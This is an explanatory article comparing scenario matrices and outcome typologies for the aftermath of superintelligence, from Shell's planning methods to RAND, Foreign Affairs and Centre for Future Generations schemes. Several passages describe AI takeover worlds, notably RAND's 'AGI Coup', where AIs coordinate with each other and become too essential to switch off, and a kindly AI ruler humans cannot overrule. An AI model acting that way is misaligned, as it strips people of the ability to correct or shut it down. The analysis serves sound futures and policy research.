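# Scenario matrices and outcome typologies for the aftermath of superintelligence

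## What outcome typologies and scenario matrices are

An outcome typology is a list of named kinds of world, meant to cover all the possibilities or at least the important ones. A scenario matrix is a grid that generates such a list by combining the possible answers to two or more open questions about the future, with each combination written up as a scenario. Computer scientists, lawyers, economists and think tanks have all drawn up such schemes for the world after superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans, and large human organisations, at almost all cognitive work. The schemes commonly have four to twelve entries, and different schemes often put the same world in different categories.

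Two typologies can classify the same world differently. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak describe Singularia, an "AI utopia" in which AIs hold the power and treat people kindly, and people cannot overrule them. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) put this world under "loss of control" in a table of failure scenarios. They accept that people there would live well, and they prefer it to a world in which humans control an AI that sometimes turns against human interests. They still count it as a partial failure because people would live at the mercy of a "digital overlord". Aaronson and Barak separate their most advanced AIs by what the AIs do to people, while Druzin and colleagues also consider whether anyone could stop them.

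Other sources divide the same world further or have no clear place for it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve scenarios by the physicist Max Tegmark, two of which have a kindly AI ruler. In one, everybody knows that the AI is in charge, and in the other it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, has one question whose top category is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and another that groups human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who imagined a flourishing but powerless humanity could reasonably have put it in either category.

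### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is well beyond that level. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose that a superintelligence must, at minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The standard specifies 2010 because experts with later technology could in principle match any superintelligence by building one of their own and giving it the problem. The definition also requires breadth, so a program that is superhuman only at the board game Go does not qualify.

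Many schemes start from a lower threshold than superintelligence. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others write about AGI or "transformative AI". A probability from one of these schemes applies to the world after superintelligence only if something links the two thresholds.

The aftermath is the lasting state of the world once people have built superintelligence, or once something has permanently prevented it. Superintelligence could be prevented, for instance, by a surveillance state that bans the research, or by humanity destroying itself first.

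A scenario is a description of one possible future, detailed enough to reason about. Futures researchers do not agree on a stricter definition, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces complaints about the confusion back to 1991. The main ambiguity here is that a scenario can describe a world at one moment, how the world got there, or both.

A critical uncertainty is a question about the future that people judge very important and very uncertain. When an author uses one as a dimension of a scheme, it becomes an axis, usually with two opposite ends. A cell is one combination of positions, one from each axis. In the table by Druzin and colleagues, the axes are control and alignment, and the kindly ruler is in the cell "aligned, loss of control".

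Human control is the ability of humans to decide, and later reverse, what AI systems do with the world. Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what a stated person or group wants, or a stated standard requires. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) also defines alignment relative to the values of "a particular entity", often called the principal. The definition allows any principal, so a superintelligence that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator. "Aligned" means "good for people in general" only if the author has chosen a principal that makes it so, and many authors don't say which principal they mean.

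Two further terms concern the number of powers in the world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off every threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, as would a kindly AI ruler that no rival could threaten. A singleton may contain many different people and groups with their own goals. In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Sorting by number of powers thus puts the kindly AI ruler in the same category as a human world republic, which neither of the two opening schemes would do.

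### Four forms of scheme

Planners had many ways of making scenarios long before they applied them to AI. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) lists 23 variations in eight categories. Schemes for the aftermath of superintelligence are mostly grids, lists of stories, trees of questions, or graded scales.

A grid's author chooses the axes, and each cell is one combination of positions on them. The number of cells is therefore the product of the number of positions on each axis. Two yes/no axes give 4 cells, three give 8, and n give 2ⁿ. Axes with two, three and four positions give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

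The number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, began a scenario project with 25 candidate variables about AI and kept nine. Nine yes/no variables have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and all 25 would have had 33,554,432. Nobody can write 512 useful stories, so an author who wants a full grid has to stay with two or three axes. With more axes, the author has to discard most of the combinations, and the reasons for discarding them then matter as much as the choice of axes.

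A list of stories describes each world separately instead of deriving it from a shared set of axes. Tegmark's twelve scenarios are the best-known example. The author can give each world whatever features make it worth thinking about, including ones that matter in only one story and so wouldn't work as axes. But two neighbouring stories may differ in five respects at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference explains a preference for one of them. A list also has no rule for generating another story or showing that none is missing.

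In a tree, the author asks one question at a time, and each answer leads either to another question or to one of the final worlds. Aaronson and Barak use such a flowchart, and one of its questions is whether civilisation will recognisably continue. Trees are compact because the author asks a question only on the branches where it makes a difference. A tree with five worlds has four yes/no branching points, whereas a full grid with four yes/no axes has sixteen cells.

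Trees are also useful for working with probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assigns one to each branch, starting with the arrival of transformative AI. The probability of an aligned AI takeover is the chance that such AI arrives, times the chance that it takes over if it arrives, times the chance that it is aligned if it takes over. With illustrative values of one half for each, the result is one eighth. The questions need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier answers.

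The graded scale orders outcomes by how good or bad they are. Grace and colleagues used five steps and asked respondents to divide 100% probability among them. Such a scale is short and easy to answer, but it leaves out who rules, how many powers there are, and what happened, so worlds that differ in all of these can share a step.

Authors also combine these forms. Druzin and colleagues rank the four cells of their grid from best to worst, and *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the future into broad categories and then ranks them by preference.

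### What the schemes are for

A scheme can do one job well and another poorly, so a fair test must start with its author's purpose.

Some authors write scenarios to help people plan. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from a project at the Centre for Future Generations, intended to inform decisions under deep uncertainty rather than to predict. The team left out worlds in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers, and to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That choice is defensible in planning, but omitting a likely outcome from a forecast would be a serious mistake.

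*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) argues that people should stop asking what will happen, as if the future were fixed, and ask what they want to happen. The survey put the twelve scenarios to the public, and the page reports the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. Because the scenarios are meant to help the public choose, a far-fetched one can be worth including if it brings out a value that the likelier ones leave hidden.

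Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities. They hope to clarify the debate about the risks by stating the assumptions behind each world. The blogger thezvi has a similar purpose in *Stages of Survival*, and even calls the result "a fake framework". Such a scheme should be judged by whether two people who disagree can use it to find where their views differ. One commenter on Aaronson and Barak's post used their scheme this way, suggesting that one camp of AI researchers worries about which of two milder worlds will come about, and another camp about which of two extreme ones.

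Forecasting requires the most clearly defined categories. Grace and colleagues asked thousands of people to attach numbers to theirs, and those numbers mean little if respondents read the categories differently. Druzin and colleagues use their grid to argue that international law obliges states to guard against human extinction by AI, and that argument requires only that the worst cell be a real possibility.

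### Exclusive and exhaustive categories

Categories are exclusive if no world falls under two of them, and exhaustive if every world falls under at least one. "Humanity goes extinct" and "AI takes control" are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. An AI might take control and then kill everyone, which fits both categories. Humans might instead survive and stay in charge, which fits neither.

The fault does its damage once someone adds up probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction 10%, AI control 15%, and the two together 8%. Simple addition gives 25%, but it counts the overlap twice. The chance that at least one of them happens is 10 + 15 − 8 = 17%. Crossing the two questions repairs the list:

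| | AI takes control | AI does not take control |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct | 8% | 2% |
| Humanity survives | 7% | 83% |

The four cells do not overlap, and their probabilities add up to 100%. This is true of any grid if the options on each axis do not overlap and cover every case. But if humans control some regions and AIs control others, the question "does AI take control?" has no clear yes or no answer, and the grid has no cell for that world until someone defines "take control" more exactly. The table also shows how easily an author can make a list exhaustive by including a cell for all the remaining outcomes. Here that is the bottom right cell, which has most of the probability but gives almost no detail about the outcomes it covers.

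Aaronson and Barak modelled their five worlds on a stricter scheme. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures about how hard certain computational problems are. We live in exactly one of those worlds, and always have. Aaronson and Barak instead concentrate on extreme cases, and they allow that the future of AI may be a mixture of their worlds or something they have not described.

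thezvi does claim full coverage. Either AGI never exists, or humans keep control of it, or AGIs take control, and both kinds of control may or may not end in catastrophe: "one of five things must result". As a matter of logic the list comes close. In the next lines, though, thezvi concedes that people disagree about which scenarios count as catastrophic and about who caused the catastrophe. Some would call the kindly ruler itself a catastrophe, because humans have lost control of the future. A list can be exclusive and exhaustive for each reader separately while two readers file the same world under different headings.

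### Four questions to ask of any scheme

The 2ⁿ cells of a grid are all real possibilities only if every answer on one axis can go with every answer on the others. Even then, some combinations may be so unlikely that drawing every cell the same size is misleading. The Centre for Future Generations addressed this by choosing variables that were as causally independent of one another as possible.

To forecast with these categories, people need to understand each one in the same way, and someone must be able to tell afterwards whether it came true. Someone would have to judge whether an outcome was "on balance good". Extinction is much clearer, but nobody would be left to check the forecast.

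An end state describes a future world at one moment, without the events that led to it. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* acknowledges that talk of endgames rests on a large assumption, that the future eventually becomes more or less stable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues for modelling "branching sociotechnical pathways" instead, because social unrest or revolution could interrupt a trend that had run smoothly for years.

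A scheme can leave out worlds because its author didn't imagine them or because of what the author chose to track. Isaac Grosof, commenting on Aaronson and Barak's post, objected that the line between their best and worst extreme worlds depends on how future humans fare. Grosof would draw it according to whether any beings, human or not, go on to lead interesting and joyful lives. One of Tegmark's twelve scenarios comes close to a good future without humans, with AIs replacing a humanity that regards them as worthy descendants. The grid by Druzin and colleagues has no cell for such a future, because all four cells describe what AI does to living people.

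## Building worlds from two or three critical uncertainties

The standard scenario matrix in business planning is a 2×2 grid of two critical uncertainties. Nobody can reliably forecast how the uncertainties will turn out, but an organisation can check how its plans would fare in each of the four resulting worlds. *Scenario Building*, a short guide from the French futures research centre Futuribles, gives this as the reason planners often use the matrix to test medium- and long-term policy, and adds that the method is quick and flexible.

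### Shell's experience with the method

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made scenario planning famous in the 1970s. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Edward Newland, with defining the practice there, and notes that the practice has "never really been about predicting the future".

One of Shell's early trials was a 2×2 matrix about France. Wack (1985) explains in *Scenarios* that Shell's French company faced two large unknowns. Natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, might become plentiful or stay scarce, and the French government might keep or liberalise rules that favoured national oil companies and limited Shell's market share. Combining these possibilities gave four scenarios.

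Wack thought the result nearly useless for making decisions, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's next set, in 1971, had four scenarios for the world oil market: business as usual, much higher taxes by oil-producing governments, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. The top managers couldn't use these either, although they regularly took large risks on exploratory drilling. Wack called such sets "first-generation" scenarios and saw them as preparation for better ones.

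The better scenarios depended on finding out which combinations could actually happen. Wack separated uncertainties from "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already occurred but whose consequences have not yet arrived. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, one can be confident of high water downstream within days. For oil, the planners compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend more revenue usefully. No country had plenty of both, so those with the most oil would have little reason to keep raising production. The planners concluded that a supply disruption was coming, whatever else remained uncertain.

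In 1972 they presented three scenarios in which the disruption happened and three in which supply remained sufficient. They included the second three to show managers how much would have to go right. One of these required every oil province to yield the necessary reserves at once, and Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of doing so.

The planners expected the disruption around 1975, but it came in autumn 1973. By Wack's account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. He decided that the real task was to change how managers pictured the world, and that well-made documents would not do that. Scenario planning's best-known success gives the 2×2 only modest support, because Wack, the field's most prominent practitioner, tried the grid early, found it unhelpful by itself, and got his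 main insight by studying what each country wanted.

### The intuitive logics procedure

*Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, a review by Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), traces codified scenario methods to the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and distinguishes three schools. Two of them, the French *La Prospective* and Probabilistic Modified Trends, rely on consultants with quantitative models to identify the most probable scenarios. The third, intuitive logics, is the school most closely associated with Shell. Its practitioners develop several scenarios through group discussion, without assigning probabilities. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that the group can agree its causes could lead to its effects.

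Published versions of intuitive logics have anywhere from five steps to more than fifteen. The 2×2 version comes down to these:

1. List the driving forces that could shape the issue, whether political, economic, social, technological, environmental or legal.
2. Rank them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are.
3. Choose two that rank high on both counts.
4. Name two opposite extremes for each, and draw them as axes.
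5. Write a story for each quadrant that explains how the world got there.

Naming the extremes of an axis is hard. UNDP, the United Nations development agency, advises planners to make them clear and specific. Its example is the pace of AI adoption, which runs from "slow, uneven adoption" to "rapid, equitable adoption". This axis combines speed with fairness, so it has no place for adoption that is rapid but very unequal, which many people expect. UNDP also tells planners to look at how the drivers influence one another, and warns that drivers with many connections often have a high impact but bring more uncertainty. Such drivers also make awkward axes, because moving along one axis changes the position on the other.

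FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, another practical guide, warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. This is a particular problem for superintelligence. A group can only rank the drivers it has thought of, and those will mostly be the ones in the news.

Wright and colleagues explain that, by convention, the basic method does not include the organisation doing the planning as an actor in the scenarios. The scenarios describe its surroundings, and its managers then ask how it could do well or badly in each. If the scenarios already included the organisation's success or failure, its managers would have nothing left to test.

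### Grid or frames

In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) note that researchers have called the 2×2 the "standard" approach in scenario planning, but find that interpretations of it vary significantly, even within the intuitive logics school. They contrast two interpretations, called "grid" and "frames" in the paper's subtitle, and argue that the method looks simple in a way that is both attractive and misleading.

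Calling a matrix a grid suggests that every possible world has a position along its axes, including worlds in the middle, and that the real world can move from one quadrant to another. Calling the quadrants frames suggests that each is a separate way of looking at the situation, and that the axes were only a device for producing four different stories.

A planner who wants a grid needs axes that vary independently and cover the whole range of answers. Frames don't have to meet either requirement, because four stories can broaden a discussion even if the axes depend on each other and the stories leave out dozens of other possible worlds. But nobody can then assign probabilities to the quadrants and expect them to add up to 100%.

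Some theorists defend doing without probabilities altogether. Wright and colleagues describe the economist Shackle's 1949 theory of "potential surprise", in which a decision-maker judges each outcome by how hard it is to believe. Suppose someone has assigned 25% to each of four scenarios and then thinks of a fifth. Any probability given to the fifth must come from the other four. Degrees of disbelief have no fixed total, so the person can find the fifth scenario believable without revising the other four. An incomplete list therefore does less harm under Shackle's theory. But the theory also supports fewer conclusions, since a planner who knows only that four worlds are believable can't say which deserves the most money.

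### Whether the method reduces bias

The evidence that Wright and colleagues review gives only weak support to supporters' common claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence in a single forecast, and some of it suggests that scenarios could increase it. When people imagine a chain of events in detail, they tend to judge the whole chain more likely than its parts allow. If a story has five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Yet a reader who finds every step convincing may believe the whole story. Writing several different stories should help, because each competes with the others, but Wright and colleagues report no measurement of how much.

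They also point out that the popular literature consists mostly of success stories, as one would expect when consultants write about their own projects. Other researchers have proposed ways to run workshops for people with different thinking styles, but nobody had tested these proposals empirically at the time of the review.

The best experimental result in the review concerns organised disagreement. In 1989 Schweiger and colleagues compared ordinary consensus-seeking discussion with two alternatives. In one, part of the group attacked a proposal the others had made. In the other, subgroups developed rival proposals and then debated them. Participants thought that both alternatives produced better results than consensus and led them to question assumptions more thoroughly. This is useful for running a workshop, but the researchers did not measure how accurately participants judged the future,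 and a group can argue in these ways without drawing a matrix.

### How the choice of axes decides which worlds appear

Consider five yes/no questions about the world after superintelligence:

- Do humans keep control of AI?
- Does a single power dominate the world?
- Do most people share in the wealth that AI creates?
- Do some AIs have experiences that matter morally?
- Does the step from AGI to superintelligence take less than a year?

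Five questions with two possible answers each give 2⁵ = 32 worlds, if every combination is possible. A matrix that crosses the questions about control and dominance fixes two answers in each quadrant and leaves three open, so each quadrant contains 2³ = 8 worlds. The quadrant with humans in control and one dominant power includes both a world republic that shares its wealth and a dictatorship whose ruler keeps nearly all of it. An author who writes one story for that quadrant has to pick one of the eight worlds, and readers may take it to represent the other seven.

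The author could have crossed any other pair. Five questions give 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 different matrices, all drawn from the same 32 worlds. The 25 candidate variables in the Centre for Future Generations project would have given 300. Adding a third axis helps only a little, because there are also ten ways to choose three questions from five, and each of the eight cells still contains four worlds.

Now suppose the author keeps the control axis but replaces dominance with shared wealth. The author also needs background assumptions to write the stories. Whenever a question is not on an axis, let the author assume that several powers exist, that most people share the wealth, that AIs have no morally important experiences, and that the transition takes longer than a year. These are the worlds that receive a story:

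| World | Control crossed with dominance | Control crossed with shared wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in control, one power, wealth shared | Yes | No |
| Humans in control, several powers, wealth shared | Yes | Yes |
| AI in control, one power, wealth shared | Yes | No |
| AI in control, several powers, wealth shared | Yes | Yes |
| Humans in control, several powers, wealth hoarded | No | Yes |
| AI in control, several powers, wealth hoarded | No | Yes |

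Changing the axis leaves two of the four stories in place. Two worlds of hoarded wealth replace the others, which were the prosperous world republic and the kindly AI ruler that Aaronson and Barak, Tegmark, and Druzin and colleagues all describe. Each of the 32 worlds still falls in some quadrant of both matrices, but the two matrices together describe only six of them. Neither describes any of the 16 worlds in which AIs have experiences that matter.

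Scenario planners reply that the ranking step exists to settle the choice, and that if everyone agrees which two questions matter most, the other nine matrices are worse. That works for a company with one clear decision. For the aftermath of superintelligence, though, the ranking depends heavily on who does it. Defence officials would probably put the number of powers near the top, and a philosopher who works on digital minds would not. Authors ought to publish the list of drivers they considered and rejected, because readers can learn a good deal from it about what the matrix leaves out.

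Authors can also go the other way, start from all the combinations, and strike out the inconsistent ones, which is known as morphological analysis.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article about American strategy towards China, sets out a matrix with three axes. It was written by Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government. They argue that confident policy proposals rest on hidden assumptions about the future of AI, and that Washington needs a way to choose under uncertainty more than another prediction.

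Their axes are three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or to "bounded and jagged" systems that are excellent at some tasks, poor at others, and eventually stop improving for a while? Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? And is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using and copying what others build? The combinations are as follows:

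| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A period as the only leading AI power |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Superintelligence spreading to many actors |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead that others can soon erase |
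| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long, grinding innovation race |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread its systems around the world |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over adoption, as with earlier technologies |

Following one policy through several worlds shows the value of the matrix. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls on AI chips as far as the government can enforce them. In World Three, the right policy depends on why catching up is easy. Controls would achieve almost nothing if China had developed its own chips and computing systems, but could still gain time if it were stealing or imitating American models. In World Seven, controls would bring less benefit and might in extreme cases hurt American efforts to spread American systems. Two officials who disagree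 about export controls might therefore agree on everything except how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, and they could then look for evidence on that question. This is the planners' strongest argument for the matrix, and it doesn't depend on the eight worlds being exhaustive.

Sullivan and Feldman mostly use their matrix as a grid. They allow for intermediate positions and want intelligence agencies to track movement along each axis and update the odds of each world. Using the matrix this way relies more heavily on the axes being independent, which they are not. Sullivan and Feldman concede that China's decision to race will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. They also expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in World Two, China would start racing almost overnight, which would turn World Two into World One. An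 analyst should treat a world that ends once its main event occurs as a temporary phase and not give it a lasting share of the probability.

The matrix also covers little of the aftermath, though this suits its purpose well enough. Four of the eight worlds have no superintelligence. The other four describe the contest to build it and the decisions immediately afterward, but say little about how the world eventually settles. No axis represents whether people can control a superintelligence, though loss of control appears within several worlds as a risk that governments must manage. Sullivan and Feldman expect to revise the matrix if superintelligence comes clearly within reach. They say the bounded worlds will then become irrelevant, and a new axis may separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence.

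### RAND's eight scenarios

The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) also describes eight worlds, but uses two axes instead of three. One axis is whether a single actor leads AGI development (centralised) or several actors race closely (decentralised). The other has four geopolitical outcomes. The report concerns AGI, though superintelligent systems appear in some of its scenarios.

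| | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | AGI development halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **Centralised** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the Multilateral Coalition, companies in several countries build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and keep the best chips from their rivals. In Cold War 2, the United States and China are at rough parity, and each pushes ahead because it fears the other. In the Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to copy, and states struggle against companies, criminals and other groups that also have it. In the Corked Bottle, the great powers sign a treaty to restrict AGI after a serious AI accident, but quietly evade it.

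In The New '90s, the United States is dominant, as it was after the Cold War, and its government directly controls the technology. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI strengthens centralised regimes, and China spreads its influence while the United States deals with unemployment and unrest. The AGI Coup is the one scenario in which humans lose control to AIs, which coordinate with each other and become too essential to switch off. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears it is falling permanently behind and considers drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan, that could lead to war.

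Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised the drafts in response. They looked for high-impact outcomes rather than likely ones, and they do not claim to cover every future. They acknowledge that the scenarios may reflect the technical concerns and blind spots of AI experts, who made up most of the interviewees. They also note that the interviewees responded to an earlier set of scenarios, not the final eight, and that the axes "are not fully independent", since geopolitical decisions affect how centralised development becomes.

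Some of the stories fit their cells loosely. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on the rest of the world, but treated it within the first two columns. Cold War 2 looks much like that outcome, but it counts as empowering adversaries because they are in a stronger position than before AGI, even though neither side is ahead. The AGI Coup is in the centralised row, yet it begins with several companies racing one another. In the Corked Bottle, AGI development has supposedly halted, yet both great powers still fund it.

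RAND has itself changed the axes it uses to sort scenarios. In *AI and Geopolitics* (2023), Pavel, Ke and colleagues sorted four near-term scenarios by who controls AI development: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations, or an international consortium of governments, companies and researchers. The drafts shown to interviewees for the later report were sorted by whether governance of AGI succeeds or fails, and the successes included a "New Renaissance" of scientific discovery under human control. The Corked Bottle kept its name in the final grid. The consortium and the New Renaissance have no cell of their own there, because the columns are divided by whether America or its adversaries gained, with no option for a benefit shared by the whole world.

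#### Does centralisation determine the outcome?

Pavel and colleagues say they designed the scenarios to demonstrate that centralisation is "a crucial determinant" of the geopolitical outcome. The grid cannot demonstrate this. Each of the four outcomes appears once in every row, so knowing that development was centralised does not rule any of them out. The researchers also wrote a story for every cell, so the grid could not have come out differently.

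Centralisation matters to the extent that it changes the probabilities of the outcomes, and the grid does not include probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives the United States a 40% chance of gaining power if development is centralised and 10% if it is not, while another gives 25% in both cases. They disagree about whether centralisation matters, but both could accept all eight of RAND's scenarios as possible.

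In the stories, causes other than centralisation matter at least as much. The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage are both centralised, but they differ in which country leads and whether AGI favours authoritarian government. The Multilateral Coalition and the Wild Frontier are both decentralised and differ mainly in how cheap AGI is to build and whether export controls work. The AGI Coup depends on a failure of alignment, which could also happen with many developers. In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues list alignment, US-China competition and the relationship between government and industry among the critical factors, alongside centralisation.

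The better support for their claim comes from the interviews and arguments about mechanism. Interviewees regularly named centralisation as critical, though not as the only thing that matters. Many expected a few AGI systems to be easier to govern than a large number, which untrustworthy actors could more easily obtain. That argument is reasonable, and governments can influence centralisation, for instance by controlling the supply of chips. But it is expert opinion about a cause, gathered before the grid was finished, and the grid adds no evidence for it. A year later, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, still found that the effect of AGI on US-China competition had received comparatively little rigorous attention.

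Using an outcome as an axis also makes RAND's matrix less helpful for planning. The New '90s scenario assumes that the United States has come out ahead, so an American official can't use it to test whether a given policy would produce that result. The official can still work backwards through the assumptions listed under each scenario and watch for signs that one is failing, as Pavel and colleagues intended. They drew on an older RAND technique, assumption-based planning, in which planners identify the assumptions behind a plan and choose signposts that would show them failing. For that purpose, the lists of assumptions are the most useful part of the report, and they would be just as useful without the matrix.

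## Combining many variables and discarding combinations

Morphological analysis varies many of the factors that a matrix with two or three axes leaves to background assumptions. The analyst gives each variable a few possible values, forms every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered the method. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes the method's purpose as investigating "the totality of relationships" in problems that have many dimensions and are hard to measure.

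Thousands of combinations are too many to inspect one at a time, so analysts compare values in pairs, a step they call cross-consistency assessment. If two values cannot both hold, analysts discard every combination that contains both. Nine yes/no variables produce 512 combinations but require only 144 judgements, because there are 36 pairs of variables with four pairs of values each. The training guide *Morphological Analysis* quotes the rule that these judgements concern only whether two conditions can coexist, not whether one causes the other.

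Comparing statements in pairs can miss a contradiction among three. For example, any two of "A is ahead of B", "B is ahead of C" and "C is ahead of A" can be true together, but all three cannot.

In a later overview, also titled *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) distinguishes three grounds for removing a pair of values. The values may contradict each other logically, they may be very unlikely to occur together in practice, or the analyst may have a normative reason to leave them out. Ritchey warns that analysts should use normative reasons with care and label them clearly. The checks can shrink a typical set of combinations by 90% or even 99%. They also test whether the concepts are clear enough to compare at all, a use that Ritchey (2015) puts first in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*.

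### Nine variables and 512 worlds

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used the method for its scenarios on advanced AI, which it finished in April 2025. The team chose 25 candidate variables that could change major decisions, such as where to direct billions in investment, and then cut the list to nine. It dropped "upstream" variables, such as a public backlash against AI or a disruption of Taiwan's chip exports, because they matter mainly through their effect on other variables. It also dropped "downstream" ones, such as job losses, because they mostly follow from other variables.

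The team also classed "decisive strategic advantage", meaning AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, as downstream, because superintelligence would probably bring it. This sensibly avoids double counting, but it removes a variable that matters a great deal for the aftermath, because an actor with such an advantage might be able to turn a multipolar world into a singleton.

These are the nine variables that remained, each with the answer yes or no:

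- **Useful agents:** AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps.
- **Automated research:** AI can make AI research and development at least three times faster.
- **Guardrails:** safeguards on closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- **Alignment:** someone knows a method that makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work.
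- **Narrow US lead:** the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- **Front-runner:** one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- **Open weights:** anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations.
- **Rivalry:** the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage.
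- **Agreement:** at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

CFG printed four exclusions:

| Excluded combination, as printed | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated research, no alignment | Misalignment is a smaller worry when AI is less capable |
| Rivalry, no automated research | AI would probably not become a top security priority |
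| Front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | Both leads cannot hold at once |
| Open weights, no guardrails | Open models matter more to policymakers when people misuse them |

The exclusions fall into groups that share no variables, so the remaining combinations can be counted in each group and the counts multiplied. Five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry remain. These are the four with automated research, and the one without it in which alignment is solved and there is no rivalry. Seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, narrow lead and agreement remain, as do three of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails. No exclusion involves useful agents, so both of its values remain. The total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

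The exclusions therefore removed 302 of the 512 combinations, or 59%, well short of the reduction Ritchey considers typical. CFG then grouped the remaining 210 into about ten clusters, based on the team's judgement about which worlds were similar. The exclusions reduced the set by a factor of about 2.4, and the clustering reduced it by a further factor of about 21.

### What the exclusions remove

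Only the front-runner exclusion rests on a contradiction, and that contradiction doesn't hold in every case. If an American developer is a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China can't be less than a year. But "less than a year ahead" is also true if the Americans are behind. The exclusion therefore removes a coherent world in which a Chinese developer leads by more than a year and no international agreement exists. CFG's explanation of the exclusion also contains an error that a consistency check should catch. It describes a narrow lead as one of at least a year, which reverses CFG's own definition. On that reading, the two conditions are compatible and there is nothing to exclude.

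The open-weights exclusion, which CFG made for relevance, has a similar problem. The explanation describes the excluded worlds as having powerful open models without large-scale misuse, but the printed pairing is open weights without adequate guardrails, where one would expect misuse. The explanation and the pairing therefore seem to exclude opposite worlds. Either exclusion leaves 210 worlds, but the two sets are different.

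The published stories fit the prose better, though not completely. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings of CFG's *The future of AI*, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open model, and hackers use the uncensored versions that spread online for a wave of cyberattacks. Another ending, "A bright winter", has widely available open models and no catastrophe. It comes close to the combination the team meant to leave out, although it is unclear from the story whether any of those models is large enough to count.

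The alignment exclusion is also about relevance. Taken literally, it means that in all 42 remaining worlds without automated research, someone has found a method for aligning AI far beyond human ability. This is strange, because AI progress could surely stall with alignment still unsolved. A more charitable reading is that the team merged the two answers to the alignment question because the difference mattered little without automated research, as one would when drawing a tree. Merging them also leaves 210 worlds, but the label on those 42 should then be "alignment either way" instead of "alignment solved".

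The rivalry exclusion is a disputable empirical judgement. Governments could spend heavily because they expect automated research to arrive, and keep spending for years if it didn't. Two of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds are similar, with China racing even though AI remains bounded.

### From 210 combinations back to two axes

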